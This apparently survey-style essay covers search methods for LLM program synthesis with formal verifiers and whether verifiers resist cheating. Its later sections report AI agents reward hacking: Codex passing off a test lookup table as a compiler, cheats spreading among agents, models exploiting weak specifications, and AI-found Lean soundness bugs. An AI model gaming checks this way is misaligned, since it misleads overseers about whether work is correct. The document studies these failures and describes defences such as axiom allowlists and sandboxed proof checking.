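Training a model against a verifier is expensive. A team can instead keep the model unchanged and improve the agent's search, meaning how it picks its next attempt and when it abandons a line of work. Program-synthesis researchers have studied such searches for decades, and since 2024 several groups have built their methods into systems around language models. These systems often prove more programs correct than the same model does alone, but they also make far more attempts, so the effect of the methods has to be separated from the effect of the extra attempts.

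### Propose, refute, repeat

The best-known method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). According to Solar-Lezama's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), he and his colleagues described the key ideas in 2006 and coined the name in 2008. The synthesis problem, ∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x)), is very hard to solve directly, so CEGIS keeps a short list T of inputs and alternates between two easier problems.

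1. **Propose.** Find a program P that meets the specification on every input in T.
2. **Refute.** Ask a verifier for an input on which P fails. If there is none, P is correct and the loop ends. Otherwise, add the input to T and return to step 1.

Suppose a synthesizer that tries short programs first is given the earlier specification for the larger of two numbers (at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them).

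| Round | Inputs in T | Candidate | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | return a | fails on (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | return b | fails on (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | if a ≥ b then a else b | correct on every input |

If the programming language includes addition, the synthesizer may try a + b before the conditional, because a + b gives the right answer on both inputs in T. The verifier would then return a counterexample such as (1, 1), and the loop would need a fourth round.

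A counterexample rules out more than the program that produced it. The input (0, 1) eliminates "return a", a × b and every other program that returns 0 there. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that the loop must end if the set of candidates is finite, because every round excludes at least one of them. If none is left, the synthesizer has shown that no candidate meets the specification.

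With infinitely many candidates, the CEGIS loop may run forever. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) proved that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't let CEGIS solve any class of problems it couldn't otherwise solve. They didn't compare how fast the two versions finish.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that even a finite search can be impractically slow. In an example from Solar-Lezama's course, the synthesizer has to choose a constant c so that x never equals y + c. No constant works, but each counterexample eliminates only one, c = x − y. With 32-bit numbers, the synthesizer would need about 4.3 billion rounds to establish that the task is impossible.

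### A language model in the same loop

A coding agent with a verifier runs a similar loop. The model proposes a program, and if the verifier rejects it, the error message serves as the counterexample. But the model only receives earlier errors as text in its prompt, and its next program doesn't have to account for them. It can repeat a mistake or undo an earlier fix, so a round may not rule out any candidate programs.

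The loop is therefore no longer guaranteed to end. If each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average. If p is zero, it never succeeds and never detects that it can't. In practice, people stop the loop by limiting turns or spending.

The error message is also less useful than a counterexample. If a correct program lacks an invariant, Dafny reports an obligation it couldn't prove but gives no failing input. A model may mistake this for a bug and change correct code. When a check produces a failing input, the harness can save it and run every later candidate on the saved inputs before calling the verifier. This restores the list T and takes almost no extra computation.

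In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) repeatedly gave Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the same prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts, until a verifier accepted its answer or ten minutes had passed. The model often wrote the same wrong program many times, even though the sampling settings allowed variety.

One test had 433 tasks, each asking for a controller that obeys a set of logical formulas about its behaviour over time. Qwen solved at most 50. GPT-5, which got one attempt per task, solved up to 229. The classical tool ltlsynt produced solutions for 396, in about five seconds on average, and a separate checker confirmed 354 of these and timed out on the rest. Newer models with more attempts would do better, but classical tools are still very strong on the narrow problems they were built for. Because these tools can't write ordinary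 software, researchers combine the tools' methods with language models.

### Searching a tree of programs

An ordinary agent edits its last attempt, so a bad early decision can spoil everything after it. Tree search keeps several attempts and chooses which to extend. Classical synthesizers often search over programs with gaps still to fill. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) searches over complete programs instead, because the verifier may report an error far from its cause.

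Their system scores each program from the verifier's report:

s = (V − αE − βW) / (V + U)

V and U are the numbers of verified and unverified functions, E and W are the numbers of errors and warnings, and α and β set the penalties for them. A file with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − α)/3. The search repairs high-scoring programs more often but still tries some of the others.

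AlphaVerus also builds up its own examples by translating Dafny programs into Verus. It keeps the translations that verify and pass a filter against cheating, and puts some of them into later prompts. The weights of the model, Llama 3.1 70B, never change.

The team tested the system on 85 functions from HumanEval and counted a function as solved if any of 256 attempts passed verification. The model solved 10 with a standard prompt and 23 with the collected examples, which accounted for most of the improvement. Ordinary repair, which revises programs in separate sequences, raised this to 25, and tree search with the same budget raised it to 28. On 78 MBPP programs, tree search solved about two more than ordinary repair. A simpler tree search, which always extends the program with the best score, did slightly worse than ordinary repair on both benchmarks.

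### Splitting a proof into subgoals

A synthesizer can also replace a hard goal with smaller ones whose solutions combine to solve it. In the second half of his thesis, Tan built a scaffold that does this for Lean. It attempts a direct proof, and if that fails, a model writes a proof sketch with named intermediate claims. The scaffold hands each claim to a worker, which may prove it, repair a failed proof or split the claim again. The scaffold then combines the resulting proofs, and Lean checks the whole proof.

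The scaffold solved a task that required joining two arrays, which direct repair (the model just fixing its own failed attempts) had not solved. It split the specification into separate claims about the length of the result, the elements from the left array and those from the right. In one failure, the scaffold never reached the proof because the model left out parentheses around an array access and Lean couldn't parse the file.

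Every configuration used the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex, on 26 tasks that it had failed to solve in an initial run.

| Configuration | Tasks solved (of 26) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct repair | 12 | 159 |
| Shallow splitting, little repair | 7 | 4,204 |
| Shallow splitting with repair | 14 | 4,945 |
| Recursive splitting | 11 | 5,962 |
| Recursive splitting, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 |
| Splitting, repair and progress checks | 17 | 5,104 |
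| Full scaffold with a proof reviser | 18 | 3,231 |

The proof reviser is a model that inspects a stuck proof and decides whether to repair it, split it further or give up. With it, the pass rate rose from 46.2% under direct repair to 69.2%, but the full scaffold made 20 times as many model calls, and each additional task solved cost about $19. Tan didn't give direct repair a comparable budget, so some of the six-task gain could come from the extra calls. With only 26 tasks, some of it could also be luck.

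In the middle rows, splitting with little repair did worse than direct repair, despite using 26 times as many calls. Adding repair doubled the splitting method's score. The largest budget didn't produce the best result. Splitting a proof seems to help only when the system also uses the verifier's feedback well and abandons bad splits early.

Tan then ran the scaffold on 42 *Verina* tasks that earlier baselines had not solved, and it solved seven, at about $43 each. He didn't rerun direct repair on those tasks, so a few more attempts with it might have solved some of the seven.

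The scaffold performed poorly on Dalek-Bench, which Tan made from the Lean verification of curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library. Each of its 190 tasks requires a main theorem and the helper lemmas it depends on. On a sample of 30 tasks, direct repair solved three, direct repair with Lean search and inspection tools solved five, and the scaffold solved two, in a run that Tan marks as unfinished. The scaffold often split proofs into claims that did not help complete them. Tan attributes the difficulty to the fact that a good proof depends on the project's existing lemmas and conventions.

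*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting with four models and gave the plain agent a much larger budget than Tan did. Its system writes programs with loops in Velvet, the verifier inside Lean. An SMT solver proves the easy obligations, and separate agents work on the others in parallel. An agent can request a change to the program or its invariants when its goal appears unprovable. The system then keeps the proofs that the change doesn't affect. This resembles CEGIS because a specific failure prompts each change.

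The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The *Verina* figures include about a dozen tasks on which the agent proved that no program could meet the specification. Clever-Loom is the team's translation of CLEVER.

| Model | *Verina*, plain agent | *Verina*, splitting | Clever-Loom, plain agent | Clever-Loom, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
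| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

The plain agent did better with three of the four models, although it was limited to 512 turns per task (16 attempts of 32 turns) and the splitting system was allowed 1,024. The team's best results, 74% and 62%, therefore come from an ordinary loop of writing, checking and fixing. The test was also stricter than the original *Verina*, because a second model rejected programs that only wrapped a library function. When the team introduced this rule, one configuration's score fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

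Splitting may be more useful on longer problems. With GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, continuing a run of the splitting system was better than starting over until about 1,200 calls, compared with 22 for the plain agent. The splitting system also verified Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is hard to prove correct, using 357 agents and Claude Opus 4.5. But people had first divided the algorithm into three routines and written a specification for each, which is a large part of the work.

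### Building the code and the proof together

Deductive synthesis derives a program from its specification. For example, a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, must return one of them, and the result must be at least as large as both. Returning a is correct if a ≥ b, and returning b is correct if b ≥ a. One of these conditions always holds, so "if a ≥ b then a else b" meets the specification, and the derivation is also its proof. The synthesizer never proposes an incorrect program such as "return a". According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, someone must supply a complete specification and enough axioms about the subject for this method to work.

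In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses the steps and the proof assistant Rocq checks them. The model can leave gaps in the code or the proof with the placeholder `Admitted`, and Rocq checks whether the rest fits together. For example, the model can represent a counter as a list whose length is the count, prove that the empty list reads as zero, and leave the increment operation for later. If the number of gaps stops falling, the system returns to an earlier state. A second agent studies the failures and either suggests helper lemmas or restarts the work with a new design.

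The team tested the system on seven specifications for key-value stores, databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. Each specification sets rules for which writes a reader must see. The system succeeded on all seven, each in at least two of three runs. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each succeeded on two, with the same prompt and limits on time and money.

For one of the seven specifications, taken from earlier published work, experts had needed 9 to 12 months to write a proof by hand. The system took 10 hours and $148. Its first design kept each machine's data in one large object, and the proof got stuck. The system then gave every key its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per key. The ordinary agents kept the layout that the specification suggested and got stuck on the same cases.

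The team also removed components one at a time. The table shows the number of successful runs, out of 21, on the seven stores and the number of tasks solved on *Verina*.

| Component removed | Runs on the stores (of 21) | *Verina* tasks (of 189) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 176 |
| Writing code and proof together | 4 | 160 |
| Suggestions of helper lemmas | 5 | 150 |
| Restarts with a new design | 8 | 167 |
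| Details in Rocq's error messages | 1 | 110 |

Codex succeeded in 5 of the 21 runs and Claude Code in 7, so the system without one of its synthesis methods did about as well as an ordinary agent. Settling the code before starting the proof greatly reduced success on the stores, but it lowered the number of tasks solved on *Verina* by only 16, because those programs are small and allow few design choices. The team helped write six of the seven specifications, which may favour its own system, but a fall from 20 successes to 4 is too large to be chance.

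Other systems separate writing code from proving it. Ma and colleagues' frozen proof specialist receives finished code. In *Maestro* (2026), a coder writes the Lean program and leaves the proof to other agents. The coder is instructed to prefer, among equally correct and efficient designs, one that is easy to reason about.

### More attempts, better feedback or better search

Extra attempts alone did little in these experiments. Agarwal and colleagues had Codex write 100 implementations, without proofs, for each of four properties of the stores, and checked the one selected for each property. The selected implementation was correct for one of the four properties when Codex had the formal specification, and for none when it had only an English description.

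*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test with a system called Forge. Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java programs that control robots, and Forge translates them into models that Dafny, Isabelle and a model checker called FDR4 can check. The proofs are about these models, so users must trust the translation. Forge turns each failure into instructions for the next draft. In 15 runs on three robots, the programs passed every check within two or three rounds. None of the 30 drafts written without feedback passed.

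Retrying alone is unlikely to explain this result. If each fresh draft had a 10% chance of passing, about the highest rate consistent with the 30 failures, at least one of three drafts would pass only 27% of the time. Many of the failures were shallow, though. All ten drafts for the smallest robot clashed with a reserved word, and all ten for the most complex one failed to compile.

Wei and colleagues also hid the verifiers' results and showed the model only the results of compiling and translating its code. All 15 of these runs ended with a program that failed at least one verifier. The loop stopped as soon as the visible checks passed, after one or two rounds, so the model also had fewer attempts. The experiment confirms that the model doesn't fix errors it can't see, but it doesn't isolate the value of detailed feedback.

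In the last row of the table from Agarwal and colleagues, Rocq still reported whether each step was acceptable, but not which goal remained or which facts were available. Withholding this information hurt performance more than removing any of the synthesis methods. CEGIS is also based on the principle that a checker should explain its rejections, but an ordinary agent that reads error messages already benefits from this.

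The search methods seem to help more on larger problems. Gloeckle and colleagues found that a plain agent usually beat splitting on small tasks, even when the plain agent was allowed fewer turns. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite on whole storage systems, with equal limits on time and money. The two studies also used different models, so a fair test would run one model both ways, at the same cost, on tasks ranging from single functions to complete systems. If structured search helps more as programs grow, it is worth building into agents for large verified systems. If newer models close the gap by planning and backtracking on their own, teams would do better to work on clearer error messages.

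## Is a program verifier harder to cheat than a test suite?

The longer an agent searches, the more chances it has to find a program that passes the check without doing the task. With tests, the agent can write code that works only on the inputs the tests use. This fails against a verifier, which covers every input, but the agent can still meet a specification that is too weak, assume something it should have proved, or exploit a flaw in the verifier.

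### Programs that fit only the tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a passing test suite can be from working software. Each of their 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole system from a written description. The reference solutions range from a 1,500-line parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel of 110,000 lines. The agent sees tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time, while hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test may do both in one query. The measure is

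Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with one above 25,000 lines.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, and submitted the table as its compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method kept the lookup table because it had the best visible score.

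A verifier with a specification of the C language would reject this table, because the table covers only 46 test programs instead of every C program.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. Much more often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together, like a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an honest programmer would also find combined features harder than single ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits limited skill as a cause, so Δ probably overstates how often agents cheat.

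Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 on the C compiler. More search didn't reliably help either. In the team's earlier work on speeding up GPU programs, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Asking the model to review its own work for cheating whenever its score jumped lowered the rate of hacking on those programs from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

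Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that de Moura criticizes for hard-coding values. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the extra failures, the compiler failed to reject an invalid program. Anthropic had developed it against a large test suite that contained only valid programs. If a formal specification had also covered only valid programs, a proof that the compiler met it would not have revealed this flaw.

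### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many teams now run several agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to abort and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had usually broken the rule against special treatment.

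In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
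| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

These rates come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row is still surprising, because the reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission and that the teammate's code shows a method that works. Both explanations may be true.

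Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the 68 lone agents who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team members who didn't receive it.

The habit partly carried over to new work. On a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

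Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agents cheated on the second problem.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% who copied an accepted one. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

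Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest code couldn't pass. Real projects have fewer tests like that, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the set-up.

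A verifier would change this experiment in two ways. Suppose a specification contains a correct general rule and a wrong value for one input. No program can meet both, so the verifier would still reject a program with a special case for that input. In a proof assistant, the agent can also prove that no program meets the specification, as the agents of Gloeckle and colleagues did on about a dozen *Verina* tasks. A machine can check that proof and reward it. With tests, an agent that honestly gives up can only leave a note for someone to read.

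### Weak specifications

Tan's first training run shows how a model can exploit specifications that it isn't allowed to change. His reward function compared the preconditions and postconditions in each answer with the originals. It also searched for statements that switch off verification. An answer that failed either check earned nothing. (Checks of this kind matter. The audit that Ma and colleagues use caught an essentially empty program that Dafny had accepted.)

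Even so, the average held-out reward rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Answers earned partial credit for compiling, so between 53% and 58% of them must have verified at the peak.

Tan then read the logged answers to five of the 265 held-out problems. As training went on, the answers became short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. Many of the answers that verified added only a tiny body to the given program. He describes three patterns.

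| Pattern | Weakness in the training task | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition allows far more than the intended result | A constant |
| Leaked solution | A helper function in the specification already computes the answer | A call to that function |
| Optimizing for compilation | Code earns partial credit if it compiles but doesn't verify | Templates that compile |

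In a problem about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result is not negative, so the model returned 0. In a problem about the remaining area of a farm, the specification defined a function that computes the area and required the result to equal its output, so the model called that function.

These two programs fail in different ways. The cowbell program is wrong, so its proof is useless to anyone who wants to pack cowbells. The farm program is correct, and a sensible programmer would also call an existing function. It is a problem only for training, because the model earned the full reward without learning to solve anything.

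Five problems are enough to show how the model earned its reward, but not how much of the rise came from weak tasks. Tan's later filtering gives a rough idea. It used ratings of how faithful each specification was, how much of the solution it leaked and how difficult the task was, and kept 196 of the 677 tasks from the programming-contest source. Some of the others may have just been too easy, but weak specifications were evidently common. Tan deliberately allowed a little leakage, since real specifications are imperfect too.

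Tan's checks for changed specifications could not have caught the cowbell program, because it did not change the specification. One ordinary test with a positive answer would have caught it, so in this case a test suite would have been harder to cheat than the verifier.

Translating a specification can also introduce errors. *CompCert4Lean (2026)* describes agents that moved a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean. If an agent translates a theorem incorrectly, Lean can still accept a proof of the incorrect version, so a successful check doesn't show that the translation preserved the original guarantee.

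### Assuming what should be proved

Other tools besides Dafny have a statement like `assume`, because people need a way to skip a proof while their work is unfinished. Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. ACL2, an older proof assistant, lets users declare a section of code trusted, where they can make the system accept that 1 + 1 = 3. An expert who sees such a declaration in a colleague's work reads that part carefully, but an agent can add one among thousands of lines that nobody reads.

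Software can detect gaps in a proof quite well. Lean turns every gap into an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. According to Lean's reference manual, one command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, including those behind the other theorems it uses. Three standard axioms are harmless. Any other axiom is a gap, an extra assumption or a sign that the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The double check marks beside a proved theorem in Lean's editor don't guarantee that the proof is complete, because they appear even when the theorem relies on an unfinished proof elsewhere.

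A list of permitted axioms is safer than a list of forbidden statements. Tan's check searched for particular statements that bypass the verifier, so it could miss any that nobody had thought to list. A check against a short list of permitted axioms rejects every other assumption, including those nobody anticipated.

### Flaws in the checker

De Moura's claim that nobody can game a proof depends on the checker being correct. Proof assistants have bugs, and their developers built them for people who wanted to prove true theorems. For example, building a Lean project can run code written by the proof's author, which is convenient among colleagues but risky if the author is untrusted.

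The worst bugs, called soundness bugs, let someone prove a false statement, from which any other statement can then be proved. Around the start of 2026, the public issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, listed 83 reports of such proofs, 74 of them closed. Honest users seldom hit these bugs, but training an agent to get proofs accepted could lead it to them.

In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a run of such flaws in Lean:

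- On July 22, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent kernel. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.
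- On September 9, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's editor gave the nonsensical proof its check marks because of a flaw in a text-handling routine outside the kernel. The company had found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.
- On September 14, Lean closed three more routes to a proof of a falsehood, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after testing with the company's internal models.

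After the Collatz case, de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). He said AIs are very good at exploiting bugs of this kind.

The Collatz case shows the risk of relying on a second kernel. Nanoda did not have the Lean bug exploited in that case, but according to Lean's release notes, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in Nanoda. If an honest mistake has a one in 10,000 chance of slipping past each of two independent kernels, it has a one in 100 million chance of slipping past both. Those odds don't apply to an attacker, who can look for a bug in each kernel and try to combine them, which takes roughly twice the work of attacking one kernel.

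Even so, more kernels help, because each one is another program that an attacker has to fool with the same proof. Nanoda caught one of the three flaws that Selsam reported and missed another, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, doesn't have the flaw that Nanoda missed. Lean also hosts an online arena where anyone can submit a new kernel.

Soundness bugs aren't unique to Lean. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, writes that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that more could turn up at any time. Most of the 2026 flaws were found by people looking for them, so they are weaker evidence of what a coding agent would do during ordinary work, where a weak specification is usually much easier to exploit than a kernel.

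Fixing a flaw in a kernel also protects every project that upgrades, whereas each project's developers have to find the loopholes in their own test suite.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted agent

Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk uses it recommends a tool called comparator, which separates the statement from the proof:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a file that contains the theorem statement, without a proof.
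2. The agent supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the agent's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is meant to keep harmful code away from the rest of the machine.
4. It exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through Lean's kernel and checks that the agent proved the original statement.

According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the permitted axioms and can turn on Nanoda as a second kernel. The user must not compile the agent's file before running the tool, since that could compromise the machine. *SafeVerify*, also listed on Reservoir, is a similar tool that compares a submitted proof with a reference statement. A marketplace that pays bounties for theorems uses it.

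Comparator would have stopped an attack through Hulin's bug, which required harmful code running alongside the kernel. It would not have stopped the Collatz proof. Lean's August release notes mark two of several soundness fixes, including the one for the Collatz bug, as affecting people who used comparator without a second kernel. So comparator blocks many attacks, but bugs in the kernel and any weakness in the sandbox remain.

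Dafny users have less of this protection because Dafny normally doesn't produce a small proof that another program can recheck. Tan and Ma and colleagues both trained mainly against Dafny, so the best-studied verifier rewards come from a tool that normally produces no such proof.

### What can be closed, and what would settle the rest

A team can stop an agent from changing the specification by comparing it with the team's own copy, and from adding hidden assumptions by allowing only a short list of axioms. Both defences are mechanical, and without them a verifier loses much of its advantage over tests. Flaws in the checker itself are harder to eliminate. Sandboxes and extra kernels make them more difficult to exploit, but no one can guarantee that none remain.

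No program can decide in general whether a specification matches what people intended, because their intention isn't written in a form a machine can compare. Automatic checks can catch obvious cases, such as a specification that a program can satisfy by always returning the same value. A verifier is therefore much harder to cheat than a test suite when people have examined the specification, but can be easier to cheat when they haven't.

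How often agents would take each route is still unknown. Vaid's design could answer part of this question. One group of agents would get problems with a faulty test, and another would get the same problems with a specification that no program can meet. Both groups would have the same rules and the same permission to give up. Researchers would count how many agents reported the fault and how many cheated by each route. With 84 agents in each group, as in many of Vaid's comparisons, they could reliably detect a difference such as 7% versus 23%.

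A second experiment would measure the effect of weak specifications by training a model against a verifier, then running hidden tests on every program that verified. The share that failed would show how often a program met its specification without doing what was intended, much as Δ does for visible tests. Tan's contest problems would be a good place to start because tests for them are easy to write. If almost none of the verified programs failed, light checks on specifications would be enough for tasks of that kind. If many failed, verification would be creating false confidence, and money would be better spent on improving specifications than on stronger proof tools.

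## Who writes the specification, and how is it checked?

A specification can be too strong and reject correct programs, or too weak and accept incorrect ones. Language models and human experts make both mistakes. A verifier often reveals that a specification is too strong, because a correct program fails to verify, but it doesn't flag one that is too weak.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. A first specification might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out that program, but not one that returns the right number of zeros. To close the gap, the specification must require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. In Dafny, with `s` as the input and `r` as the output, this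 takes two postconditions:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. If the author writes `set` by mistake, the specification allows a program to turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. If the author writes `<` instead of `<=` when comparing elements, the specification is too strong, and no program can meet it for the input [2, 2].

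Preconditions can also be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a search that returns the first position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each element to be larger than the last | It excludes the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
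| The precondition checks only the array's length | It admits the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] |
| The postcondition allows only positions where the number occurs | It rejects the correct answer −1 |
| The postcondition accepts any matching position | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

A correct binary search fails to verify if the precondition allows unsorted arrays or the postcondition rules out returning −1, so the author has a chance to notice the mistake. It still verifies if the precondition excludes arrays with repeated numbers or the postcondition accepts the index of any match, so the author gets no such warning.

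### Measuring strength

One way to measure a specification's strength is to count how many deliberately wrong outputs it rejects. The table shows which of five wrong outputs for the input [3, 1, 2] each version of the sorting specification accepts.

| Specification | Wrong outputs accepted | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| In order | [], [0, 0, 0], [1, 2], [1, 2, 2] | 1/5 |
| In order, same length | [0, 0, 0], [1, 2, 2] | 3/5 |
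| Rearrangement of the input | [3, 1, 2] | 4/5 |
| In order and a rearrangement | none | 5/5 |

The score depends on which wrong outputs are chosen. If all five had been out of order, the first specification would have scored 5/5. A specification that rejects everything would also score 5/5, so a good specification must also accept the correct output [1, 2, 3]. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) applies the same idea to whole programs, using tests for correct behaviour and deliberately altered versions of each program that a good specification should reject.

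*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) checks a specification without choosing examples, by using Dafny to try to prove that every output the specification allows equals the program's output. In the paper's example, a method returns the larger of a and b, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, the method returns 2 but the postcondition also allows 5, so the specification is too weak and the proof fails.

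A successful proof covers every input, but the test penalizes specifications that deliberately leave something open, such as the one for `Find`, which allows any match. It also compares the specification with the code, not with what people wanted. The best model Zeng and colleagues tested produced matching code and specifications for 2.65% of a set of new problems, and many of those solutions had simplified the task.

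### Training a model to write stronger specifications

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task as Re:Form, in which a model adds the specification and proof annotations to a finished Dafny program. Re:Form compared the model's specification with a reference and gave a yes-or-no result, whereas *SpecRL* gives a graded reward for the specification's strength.

Before training, another language model proposes about five inputs for each program. The program runs on them, and the model changes each output into three plausible wrong ones. After removing duplicates and broken tests, the team had about 12 wrong outputs per program. The full set of 58,256 cost about $250.

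The running example is a function that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty array, the wrong output is 99. One specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, one of the four wrong outputs, so its strength is 1/4. A stronger specification also requires the result to be in the array. It rejects 14 and 100 too, for a strength of 3/4, but still doesn't constrain the result for an empty array.

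The reward adds up four stages, and an attempt that fails one stage earns nothing from the later ones:

r = 0.05 (contains Dafny code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

If both specifications verify, the weaker one scores 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. An attempt scores zero if it changes the program, uses `assume` or includes an empty condition such as `ensures true`.

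Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a graded reward with the example of a method that checks whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires only that such an item exist if the method returns true, so a method that always returns false would meet it. A model trained with a reward in the style of Re:Form added that the method must return true if the first item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference, so it earned the full reward, although it rejected only five of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the graded reward wrote a specification that requires the method to return true exactly when any item in the list matches, and it rejected all eight.

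The team then tested its models on 232 programs from a different source, adapted from programming contests and averaging 227 lines. It used none of these programs for training or for choosing checkpoints. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with eight attempts per program.

| Model | Verified (%) | Wrong outputs rejected (%) | At least as strong as the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
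| Fine-tuning only | 11.2 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| With Re:Form-style reward | 14.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| With graded strength reward | 16.8 | 27.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 22.8 | 26.3 | not reported |

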